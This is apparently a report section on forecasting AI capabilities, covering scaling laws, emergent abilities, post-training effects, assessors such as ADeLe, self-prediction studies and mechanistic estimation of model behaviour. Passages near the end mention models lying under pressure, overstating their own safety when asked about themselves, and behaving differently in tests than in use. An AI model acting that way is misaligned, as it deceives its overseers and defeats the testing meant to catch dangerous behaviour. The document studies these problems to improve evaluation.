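Another reason applies even when forecasters measure the loss on the test questions. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* A system gets a question right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than each of the wrong ones. Suppose a small system gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, with the rest spread over words that aren't among the options. A larger system gives them 4% and 5%. The larger system has a lower loss because it gives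 the correct answer a higher probability, but it gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, forecasters must also predict the probabilities of the wrong answers, which change much less regularly with scale.

OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems in which a program passes if it gives the right outputs. The average of −log(pass rate) fell roughly as a power law in training computation, and OpenAI extrapolated this trend from systems trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller systems had done on them. It recorded its forecasts before GPT-4's training finished. The forecast it published in detail, for the third-easiest group, was very accurate. The others were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast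 on the easiest group.

This was a success, because OpenAI could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit the result. But the method only works if smaller systems sometimes succeed. If a small system never solves a problem, its pass rate is zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so there is no curve to extend. OpenAI left out the hardest problems, which are the ones people would most like to forecast.

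The same report describes a task on which a forecast would have failed. In "hindsight neglect", the system has to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Several earlier systems had done worse on this task as they grew larger, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right.

Failures like this are common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed results on 46 tasks and found that only 39% closely fit the usual scaling law. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to be useful. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment, such as measuring the loss on a different body of text, could change the trend completely.

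The figure of 39% probably makes forecasting look worse than it is for large systems. The data came from Gadre and colleagues (2024), whose biggest system had about 7 billion weights, and many of the tasks were too hard for systems of that size. Gadre and colleagues had used the data to forecast an average over a selection of tasks, from experiments with a twentieth of the computation, and the forecasts were close. The two results are compatible, since errors on single tasks can cancel in an average. But the average doesn't show whether a particular one of the 46 tasks is predictable.

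### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) drew attention to tasks on which scores jump suddenly as systems get larger. It calls an ability emergent if smaller systems lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller systems' results would not have predicted it. One example is a set of arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers. The scores of GPT-3 versions stayed close to zero as their training computation grew over several orders of magnitude, then rose well above chance at about 2 × 10²² operations.

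Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task takes ten steps, a mistake in any of them spoils the answer, and mistakes are independent. The chance of a correct answer is then the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per step | Correct answers on ten steps |
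|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy per step can rise steadily with scale while the share of correct answers stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A small test makes the rise look even more abrupt. If each problem takes ten steps and a model has a 50% chance of getting each step right, a test of 100 problems has a 91% chance of recording no correct answers, while a test of 10,000 would be expected to record about ten.

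Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong symbols in each answer, and the improvement became smooth. They found that over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires the whole answer to match exactly, and the other gives credit only if the system ranks the right option first. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

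This makes forecasting easier, up to a point. Performance looked unpredictable partly because the wrong thing was being measured. If forecasters can measure accuracy per step in small systems and it follows a smooth curve, they can extend the curve and convert the result into a forecast for the whole task.

But the arithmetic doesn't explain why accuracy per step improves or how fast. The jump also still matters in practice. A program that is 90% correct is no use to somebody who needs it to work, and a small gain per step turns a system that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. Small errors in forecasting accuracy per step also produce large errors in the predicted score. If forecasters expect 95% accuracy per step and the true figure is 90%, they will predict a score of 60% on a 10-step task and get 35%. On a 50-step task, they would predict 8% and get 0.5%.

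The scoring rule can't explain every surprise either. Raising a steadily improving accuracy to a power bends the curve, but it can't make the curve fall and then rise, as scores on hindsight neglect did. Some learning also really is abrupt. Saxe and colleagues' linear networks learn each pattern in a sudden burst, and their squared error, a smooth measure, drops just as quickly. This shows that a smooth measure doesn't guarantee smooth progress, although these jumps happen during training and not from one size of system to the next.

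Rushing and Gomez-Lavin make a different complaint about claims of emergence, that experiments can't refute them. They separate a weak scaling hypothesis, that loss falls as a power law, from a strong one, that new abilities appear unexpectedly as loss falls. Experiments could refute the weak hypothesis, for example by showing that loss stops falling, but the strong one doesn't specify which abilities will appear or at what scale.

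Forecasts of this kind have become only a little more precise since 2024. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of the company's loss figures since GPT-3.5. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a system at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The company expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. This forecast would be hard to prove wrong because it doesn't name the capabilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

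### One recipe, different systems

The same training recipe can produce more than one system, which the forecasts so far have not accounted for. Developers start from random weights and shuffle the training data, and a number called the seed controls both. If they change only the seed, they get different weights.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a recipe underspecified if it can produce many systems that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. In one experiment, they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the seed. The standard deviation of the classifiers' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and about 2.4 points on pixelated versions of them. The team found similar differences in medical imaging, language systems and predictions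 from patients' records.

Training data usually allow a network to do a task in several ways. A network might recognise a cow by its shape or partly by the grass around it, and if nearly every cow in the data stands on grass, both ways give nearly the same loss. The random seed then influences which one the network learns. Even an accurate forecast of the loss could not reveal which one it learned.

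For some skills, the random seed used in training can determine whether a network succeeds. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks many times on simple sequence tasks, such as counting, and tested them on sequences longer than any in training. The results often fell into two clusters, success and failure, with few networks in between. The share that succeeded changed gradually with network size.

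Random variation between training runs could also explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Suppose the chance that a run succeeds rises smoothly from 10% at one size to 90% at a size a hundred times larger. A developer who trains one system at each size will probably see several failures followed by several successes, and may conclude that the ability appears at a critical size. With other random seeds, the jump would have come at a different size.

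Variation between training runs also changes what a forecaster should try to predict. If 30% of runs score 95% and the rest score 5%, the average is 32%, which no system scores. A useful forecast would give the chance of each outcome. Nobody can train a frontier system fifty times to estimate that chance, so forecasters would have to estimate it from small systems and assume it changes smoothly with scale.

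The size of the seed's effect in the largest systems is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues also found variation between seeds in language systems' scores on MMLU, but their clearest results come from small networks and artificial tasks. A broad benchmark averages over many skills, so it will hide most of the effect. A narrow skill could still depend on the seed, and the developer would then have to test the system to find out whether it has that skill.

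### Training that the loss does not measure

When OpenAI made its forecasts for GPT-4, it could largely ignore the training that came after pretraining, the stage in which a system learns to predict text. According to OpenAI's report, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before this later training and 74.0% after it. So a good forecast of the pretrained system was also a good forecast of the finished one.

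Developers now use large amounts of reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for answers that pass a check and teaches it, among other things, to reason at length before answering. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that Anthropic can use loss to forecast how strong a system will be after pretraining, but that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

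Systems with similar loss can differ widely in capability. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning system o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. The research group Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147 on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The best systems have gained about 17 points a year on that index, so with either score, o3 is more than a year of progress ahead of GPT-4o.

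As thezvi points out, loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A forecaster in 2023 who knew only the loss of every OpenAI system through the end of 2025 would have predicted no improvement in capabilities.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) defends loss as a measure by arguing that the other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. This may be right, but it doesn't help forecasters much, because a capability forecast has to include how well developers will harness that intelligence.

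*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) measures how much AI systems improve when pretraining loss stays the same. Ivanov fitted a formula to 19 reasoning systems with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The formula estimates each system's score on Epoch AI's index from the loss of its pretrained version and its release date. When two systems had the same loss but were released a year apart, the later one scored 6.9 points higher on average. The best open-weight systems improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of that pace (confidence interval 35% to 75%) would have continued without any improvement in loss.

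The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, but Ivanov fitted it to these 19 systems and did not use it to forecast new ones. The release date is also not part of how a system is trained. It stands in for everything developers learned about later training during those 18 months. Anyone who uses the formula for next year's systems has to assume that developers will keep learning at the same rate.

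Reinforcement learning doesn't improve all capabilities equally. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability. Three jumped around the time reasoning systems arrived, then rose two to three times faster than before. The fourth, based on a benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 gives systems five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. Forecasting a particular skill therefore requires knowing what developers rewarded, as well as how much reinforcement learning they did.

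### Trends that broke in 2026

Even loss became harder to forecast in 2026. The independent evaluators Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 systems in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. From 2022, loss fell by about 0.022 a year, but after February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76, the level at which the mathematical breakthroughs began, would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate but takes less than one at the new rate.

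The power law alone predicts the opposite. In the worked example above, successive tenfold increases in computation lower the loss by 0.21, 0.16, 0.13 and 0.10. If computation grows at a steady rate, the loss should therefore fall more and more slowly. So either OpenAI's computation grew much faster than before, or the company changed its recipe, or the measurements are misleading.

The measurements may be unreliable. thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, partly because OpenAI measured the loss on code, and newer systems train on more code. Ivanov tested open-weight systems on web text and other material as well as code and got much the same results, so the choice of code is less likely to explain the whole break.

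A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), proposes a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a system from about March 2026, as two years of research arriving at once. Loss would then have fallen quickly because the company was catching up, and the fast trend might not last. This explanation fits the dates well, but it is a guess about what happened inside the company. If it is right, the developers' own forecasts may have been accurate, and only outsiders, who had just the trend over time to extrapolate, were bound to be wrong.

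Outsiders would not have done much better by guessing how much computation went into training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said people tend to overestimate how much computation the company uses. Most of the Claude systems it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Much of their capability came from better methods and data.

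Data may matter most. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small systems on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data improved the systems as much as a 12-fold increase in computation, and better architectures and training methods as much as a 3.7-fold increase. They compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is not a fair comparison between systems trained on different text. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, far fewer than a frontier system, so the proportions may differ for frontier systems. But a scaling law fitted to systems trained on one year's data would have given wrong predictions for systems trained on the next year's.

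### Removing a skill from the recipe

If training determines what a system can do in any simple way, developers should be able to remove a skill by removing the data that teach it. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It planned to publish the system's weights, which can't be undone, so it cut material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system scored 90.5% on a hacking test before the removal and 81% after it, compared with 33% for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

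It was easy to predict that removing the cyberattack material would lower the new system's score, but not by how much. The system had scored 57.5 points higher than its predecessor, and the removal lowered its score by only 9.5 points, so about five-sixths of the gain must have come from something else.

Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new system has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. This suggests that the remaining skill came from that later training. To exploit a flaw in a program, a system has to read code, guess how it fails, try something and learn from the error message, and it can practise all of this on harmless programming tasks. The pretraining data probably also included a good deal about security. A list of the topics in the later training data would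 therefore have been a poor guide to whether the system could hack.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was also better at exploiting software flaws than expected. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put this ability about seven months ahead of trend, but found the practical gain in discovering flaws unclear. Based on the earlier trend, people would have expected a system this good at exploiting flaws in about November, so anyone who had used that trend to decide when to start testing for the skill would have started too late.

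Mythos was also ahead in agentic coding, where a system works on software by itself over many steps. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks the most likely reasons are chance and an unusually large increase in training computation. If computation was the reason, Anthropic could have predicted some of the jump from its training recipe, but people who knew only the release dates of earlier systems could not. A trend over time can substitute for a forecast based on the recipe only while recipes change at a steady pace.

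### How far forecasts from the recipe reach

Loss is the quantity developers can forecast best. With a fixed training recipe, they have predicted it for systems using ten thousand times more computation than the ones they extrapolated from, a much larger extrapolation than aircraft engineers would normally trust. The best forecasts of test scores extrapolate less far, by a factor of a thousand for GPT-4's programming problems and twenty for Gadre and colleagues' average score, and they depend on smaller systems already succeeding some of the time.

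A forecast for one narrow skill is much less reliable at any distance. It can fail because the skill takes many steps, because the random seed affects the result, or because the developers rewarded something during reinforcement learning that happened to improve the skill. The Kimi result is the most worrying case for anyone who hopes to skip dangerous tests. The developers knew the training recipe and changed it to weaken a particular skill, but they still had to run the system to learn how much of the skill was left.

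Developers already use these forecasts to decide whether a large training run is worth the money. That decision depends on the system's broad quality, and a mistake mainly wastes money and time. Deciding whether the finished system is safe to release depends on particular skills, and knowing how the system was trained can at best help testers choose which of those skills to examine more closely.

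## Do results on some tasks predict results on others?

After training, developers can test a system on some tasks and use the results to forecast its performance on others. The simplest forecast is that the system will do about as well on new tasks as it did on old ones, but this can be badly wrong even when the tasks look alike. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small DeepSeek system tested on OlymMATH, a collection of olympiad-style mathematics problems. The system solved 61.8% of the problems in the easy half and 13.3% in the hard half.

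### Assessors

A more useful forecast would cover each task separately. The research field called Predictable AI aims to predict which inputs a system will succeed on. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that predicting success is more practical than making a system work on every input, because people can use an unreliable system safely if they know where it fails. For example, a team cleaning data with language systems could send each record to the cheapest system likely to get it right, and hold back the records that no system is likely to get right.

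Assessors are programs that learn from a system's successes and failures on some tasks to predict its results on others. Hernández-Orallo and others proposed the idea in 2022. An assessor learns from tasks that were not in the system's training data, and it can be much smaller than the system. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small language model predicted nearly half of a larger one's failures. People seem to be worse at this. In a forecasting game by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, they did only slightly better than chance at predicting which questions GPT-4 would answer correctly.

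Most assessors rely on features of the text that people can't interpret, and they predict poorly on tasks unlike those they learned from. Zhou and colleagues designed a method called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", to reduce both problems.

### How ADeLe works

ADeLe describes tasks and systems on the same 18 scales. Eleven concern general abilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe. Five concern knowledge, for example of the natural sciences. The last two measure how unusual the task is and how long a competent person would need to complete it.

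Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". The levels reflect how rare success is among people, so a task's level doesn't change when better AI systems come out. At level 3, for example, a group would need roughly 10³ people to have a 95% chance of including at least one who could do the task.

The method has four steps:

1. A language system, GPT-4o, rates each task on every scale, following written guidelines with examples. It also estimates how hard the answer is to guess, which gives a nineteenth number.
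2. Evaluators run the system they want to study on a large set of rated questions, called the ADeLe battery. It has 16,108 questions, which belong to 63 kinds of task from 20 benchmarks.
3. They use the results to draw up the system's ability profile, with one number for each of the 18 scales.
4. They train an assessor to predict the system's successes and failures from the 19 numbers that describe each question.

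In a preprint with the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's ratings with the consensus of five people. Agreement averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

To find a system's ability on one scale, evaluators select the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They calculate the system's success rate at each level of demand and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results. The system's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, a large system from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, so it should answer about half of the questions at that level correctly. Unlike a benchmark score, this number doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test includes.

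Suppose a task asks whether a landlord's e-mail counts as written notice under a certain lease and offers four possible answers, and GPT-4o rates its demands at 4 for applied knowledge, which includes law, and 3 for logical reasoning. Suppose also that a system's ability is 2.5 for applied knowledge, 4 for logical reasoning, and 3 levels above the task's demand on each of the other 16 scales.

Zhou and colleagues offer a simple formula for comparing the two profiles. If *a* is the system's ability on a scale and *d* is the task's demand, the chance of success on that scale is

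*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*a* − *d*)))

This gives 18% for applied knowledge, 73% for logical reasoning and 95% for each of the other scales. The chance of guessing correctly is 25%. The formula then combines the 19 numbers into a single forecast:

*S* = [(*p*₁^*r* + *p*₂^*r* + … + *p*₁₉^*r*)/19]^(1/*r*)

With *r* = 0.25, the value that worked best, the forecast is 82%. That is much too high if the answer depends on knowing the law, because an average of 19 numbers can stay high despite one serious weakness.

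The assessor is better at this because it learns from the system's own results. It is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that each sort tasks by yes-or-no questions about the ratings, such as whether the demand for applied knowledge is above 3. If the system failed most of the battery's questions above that level, the assessor can forecast failure on a task that is also above it, even if the task is easy in other ways. The assessor can still go wrong because the same scale covers law, medicine and engineering, so a system that knows a lot of medicine and no law would look better at this task than it is.

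### How accurate the forecasts are

Researchers judge assessors mainly by two numbers. The first, AUROC, is the chance that the assessor gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. AUROC doesn't show whether the probabilities are right, because halving all of them would leave it unchanged.

Calibration error measures how far an assessor's forecasts are from the system's actual success rates. Researchers group tasks with similar forecasts and compare each group's average forecast with the system's success rate on those tasks. If the forecasts in a group average 70% and the system succeeded on 60% of the tasks, the gap is 0.1. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. An assessor that forecast the system's overall success rate for every task would have almost no calibration error,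 but its AUROC would be only 0.5.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate assessor for each of 15 systems from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. They tested the assessors on new questions of familiar kinds, then on kinds of task they had withheld from training, and then on whole benchmarks they had withheld. These are the averages, with more weight on the more accurate systems:

| What the assessor had not seen | AUROC | Calibration error |
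|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.838 | 0.011 |
| The kind of task | 0.811 | 0.024 |
| The benchmark | 0.747 | 0.038 |

The figures come from the *Nature* version, except for the calibration error of 0.011, which is from the preprint. The two versions' figures differ by at most 0.002.

The low calibration errors make the forecasts useful for large batches of tasks. An error of 0.038 means the predicted number of successes in 1,000 tasks would be wrong by at most about 38, if the assessor did as well on those tasks as on the withheld benchmarks.

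Decisions about single tasks are harder. Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks, of which the system would do 800 correctly, and wants to screen out 90% of the 200 failures. If the assessor's scores for successes and for failures follow bell curves of equal width, the company would also have to reject about 360 of the 800 successes with an AUROC of 0.838, or about 510 with an AUROC of 0.747. In the second case, 20 failures would remain among about 310 accepted tasks, so the failure rate would fall from 20% to about 6%. That may be worth it if mistakes are expensive and people can do the rejected tasks.

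Some publicity for the method is more optimistic. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes it as predicting performance on "any tasks". Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for systems such as GPT-4o. That figure is probably GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882 on familiar kinds of task, not the share of forecasts that were right. That share would also be easy to misread. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the battery correctly, so forecasting success every time would have been right 84% of the time.

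ADeLe's main advantage over other assessors is on unfamiliar tasks. Zhou and colleagues also trained a language model with 8 billion weights to predict results directly from the text of the questions. This took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each system, compared with 4 seconds on a laptop for the random forest. The two did equally well on familiar kinds of task, but on withheld benchmarks the language model's AUROC fell to 0.692. The AUROC of an assessor based on the average meaning of the words in each question fell to 0.480, slightly worse than guessing.

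It is less clear how much the 18 scales matter. An assessor using only GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty from 1 to 5 had an AUROC of 0.729 on familiar kinds of task and about 0.70 on withheld benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues' claim that ADeLe beats such alternatives by a large margin is fair for familiar tasks, but on withheld benchmarks a single difficulty rating provides about four-fifths of ADeLe's improvement over guessing.

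### What the method still needs from tests

Like any assessor, ADeLe depends on earlier tests of the system, so it can make later tests unnecessary but not the first ones. Zhou and colleagues found that a smaller set of 6,179 questions gives nearly the same profile, so the first round can be shorter. But developers have to repeat that round for each new system, and before a system exists they can only forecast its results from the training recipe.

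The battery is also becoming too easy. The strongest of the 15 systems, o1, dates from 2024, and the battery has few questions at level 5 or above. When a system succeeds on more than half of the level-5 questions, evaluators have to extend its curve to estimate its ability. Zhou and colleagues assume that every system's success rate falls to zero at level 20, so their estimates for strong systems depend partly on that assumption.

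Systems that reason at length before answering were harder to predict on unfamiliar benchmarks. The assessor for o1 had an AUROC of 0.853 on familiar kinds of task but only 0.710 on withheld benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because the battery lacks very hard questions. If so, a battery with harder questions would help, but until someone builds one, ADeLe will probably predict today's leading systems less well than the published results suggest.

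The method is appealing for dangerous tasks because GPT-4o can rate a task from its description, without anyone carrying it out. An evaluator could compare the demands of designing a pathogen with a system's profile. But the assessor would have been trained on ordinary exam questions with ordinary prompts, so its forecast would be an extrapolation, and it wouldn't show what the system could do with the best prompts and tools.

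### Can a system predict its own results?

Developers would not need a battery of tests if they could ask a system what it can do and trust the answer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether such answers are reliable. They used nine systems and ran three of them both with and without reasoning, for 12 versions in all. They divided each of nine benchmarks into conditions, such as the subjects of an exam, and measured how often each system showed a given behavior in each condition. They then compared 15 methods of predicting those rates.

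Eight of the benchmarks concern behaviour, such as lying under pressure or abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. Only one measures capability. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation:

| Source of the prediction | All nine benchmarks | Capability only |
|---|---|---|
| The system, given a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
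| The system, given the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The same, but asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other systems' predictions about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other systems' measured results | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The systems' descriptions of themselves were almost useless. Showing them the questions helped, but they did about as well when asked about AI agents in general, so they were probably judging the questions rather than using knowledge of themselves. Larger systems were not detectably better. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that systems learn a general picture of AI assistants from their training text, and that nothing in training rewards them for keeping track of their own tendencies.

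When asked about themselves by name, the systems also predicted higher capability and less harmful behaviour than when asked about a generic agent. Training four systems on records of their own results made them better at predicting the behaviour in those records, but it also changed that behaviour.

These experiments tested predictions of average rates, not a system's confidence about a particular question. That confidence can be informative, but Zhou and colleagues cite an assessor that predicted results on more than 100 kinds of task better than the systems' own confidence did.

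The correlation of 0.83 is encouraging for prediction in general, because subjects that are hard for one system tend to be hard for others. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in the capability results was specific to one system. A developer could therefore use older systems' results to forecast which subjects a new system will find hardest. But the correlation doesn't show how high the new system's scores will be, and older systems' results are little help in predicting a skill that none of them had.

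### Agents

The ADeLe battery consists mostly of questions with a single answer, but developers increasingly use AI systems as agents, which work through many steps with tools and are expensive to test. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) puts the average cost of running one agent on SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of software repairs, at $350 to $500.

To predict results on four coding benchmarks, they used item response theory, a method from the design of human exams. It gives each test-taker an ability and each task a difficulty, which researchers estimate together from a table of past successes and failures. Ge and colleagues split an agent's ability into a part for the language system, *m*, and a part for its harness, *h*. If the task has difficulty *b*, the chance of success is

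1/(1 + e^(−(*m* + *h* − *b*)))

This lets them predict results for a new pairing of a system and a harness if they have results for each in other pairings. The formula assumes that a harness helps every system by the same amount, which may be wrong for harnesses like the one OpenAI adapted to its own systems for ARC-AGI-3. The formula also can't predict results for a system that nobody has tested.

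Ge and colleagues estimate a new task's difficulty from materials such as the problem statement, existing code, tests and a correct solution. Their predictions were significantly better than simple averages on all four benchmarks. This is useful to people who write benchmarks, since they already have the solutions, but someone who wants to know whether an agent can fix a new fault usually doesn't have one.

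Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tried to predict difficulty across a wider range of tasks, using 5,230 from 17 benchmarks in areas including web browsing, mathematics and cybersecurity. They had a language system reason about each task without attempting it, then measured how uncertain smaller systems were when predicting each token of that reasoning, and combined these measurements with other features of the task. They estimate that for a benchmark of 100 tasks, the method needs 25 times fewer tokens than running ten agents on every task.

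The predictions were modestly accurate. On benchmarks that the predictor had partly seen, the correlation between the predicted and actual order of difficulty was 0.399. On unseen benchmarks it was 0.225, compared with 0.101 when using only the length of the task description.

Krsteski and Meyer also found that a useless predictor of difficulty can have a high AUROC. When they gave every task the same difficulty, AUROC was still 0.715, because they had pooled the results of many agents and the better agents succeed more often. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised AUROC to 0.806, though this can't distinguish between tasks within a benchmark. ADeLe avoids the first problem by training a separate assessor for each system. But Zhou and colleagues pooled questions from 20 benchmarks, so part of their AUROC may come from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones.

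Another option is to replace expensive agent tests with cheap questions. *PACE* (2026) points out that repairing software requires planning, writing code and checking it, and that simpler benchmarks already measure these skills. It proposes choosing, from those benchmarks, the questions that best predict agents' results. But agents also have to recover from their own mistakes and cope with unreliable tools, which a single question hardly tests.

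Even weak predictions can help evaluators find faults in their tests. If a task turns out much harder than predicted, it may be impossible to complete or the grading may be wrong. If it turns out much easier, the system may have seen the answer in training. Krsteski and Meyer suggest using these gaps to decide which tasks to inspect, but this requires running agents on the tasks first.

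## Can capabilities be computed from the weights more cheaply than they can be tested?

An assessor learns from a system's past successes and failures, so it is little help in predicting behaviour that has never appeared in a test. The developer still has the weights, and some researchers want to calculate such behaviour from them.

Their main reason is that testing can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a system gives dangerous help in response to one prompt in a billion. A developer who tries a million random prompts has about a 0.1% chance of seeing this. If people then send the released system a billion prompts a day, it will give dangerous help about once a day. A system may also behave differently in tests than in use, in which case more tests of the same kind would not help.

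The most ambitious attempt comes from the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety. The center aims to calculate a system's average score. This average is the success rate if evaluators score successes at a task as 1 and failures as 0, and the probability of a disaster if they score disasters as 1 and everything else as 0. Evaluators usually estimate the average by sampling, which means running the system on random inputs and averaging the results.

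### Estimates that do not extrapolate

The Alignment Research Center wants "mechanistic" estimates, which follow from the structure of the weights and never assume that unseen inputs resemble seen ones. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) acknowledges that the centre has no exact definition of "mechanistic".

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with an example. Suppose a network turns strings of 20 ones and zeros into a number, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests that the outputs average 0. Somebody then tests it on 100 strings and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it counts the 100 known results and keeps the value 0 for the other million or so strings. If the network does output 1 for every string, the mechanistic estimate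 will be far too low until somebody explains why it does.

People don't have to understand these explanations, unlike those in most interpretability research. The centre imagines them written in a formal language for a program to use. An explanation could be as large as the network itself and just as hard to read.

The program may also run the network. Suppose a network takes 100 bits as input but its output depends on only 10 of them. Once an explanation identifies those 10, the program can run the network on all 1,024 combinations and get the exact average output. Even when it runs the network, mechanistic estimation avoids guessing about inputs that nobody has examined.

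### The matching sampling principle

The centre conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always be at least as good as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

Let *M*_θ be a network with weights θ that takes two random inputs, a context *c* and a further input *x*. For example, *c* might specify the subject of an exam and *x* the question. An evaluator wants the average output for a given context, E*ₓ*[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)]. If the evaluator averages the network's outputs on 1/ε² random values of *x*, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output.

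According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator *G*, and every set of weights has an explanation π, with π no longer than a constant multiple of the weights. Together they must satisfy a limit on time,

time(*G*) = O(time(*M*_θ)/ε²)

and a limit on error,

E_c[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E*ₓ*[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var*ₓ*[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)]]

The estimator takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times, and its squared error, averaged over contexts, is no larger than that of sampling with those runs. If ε is 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs. For a success rate near 50%, sampling's typical error is then half a percentage point, and the estimator has to do at least as well.

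Without the context, the explanation could contain the average and the estimator could read it out. A random context prevents this trivial solution because there are too many averages to list.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that the conjecture would let someone estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. The centre believes the conjecture because if a network's average output differs from what a simple analysis predicts by more than chance could explain, some structure in the network must be responsible, and an explanation can describe that structure. In the worst case, the centre expects only to match sampling, but it hopes to do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

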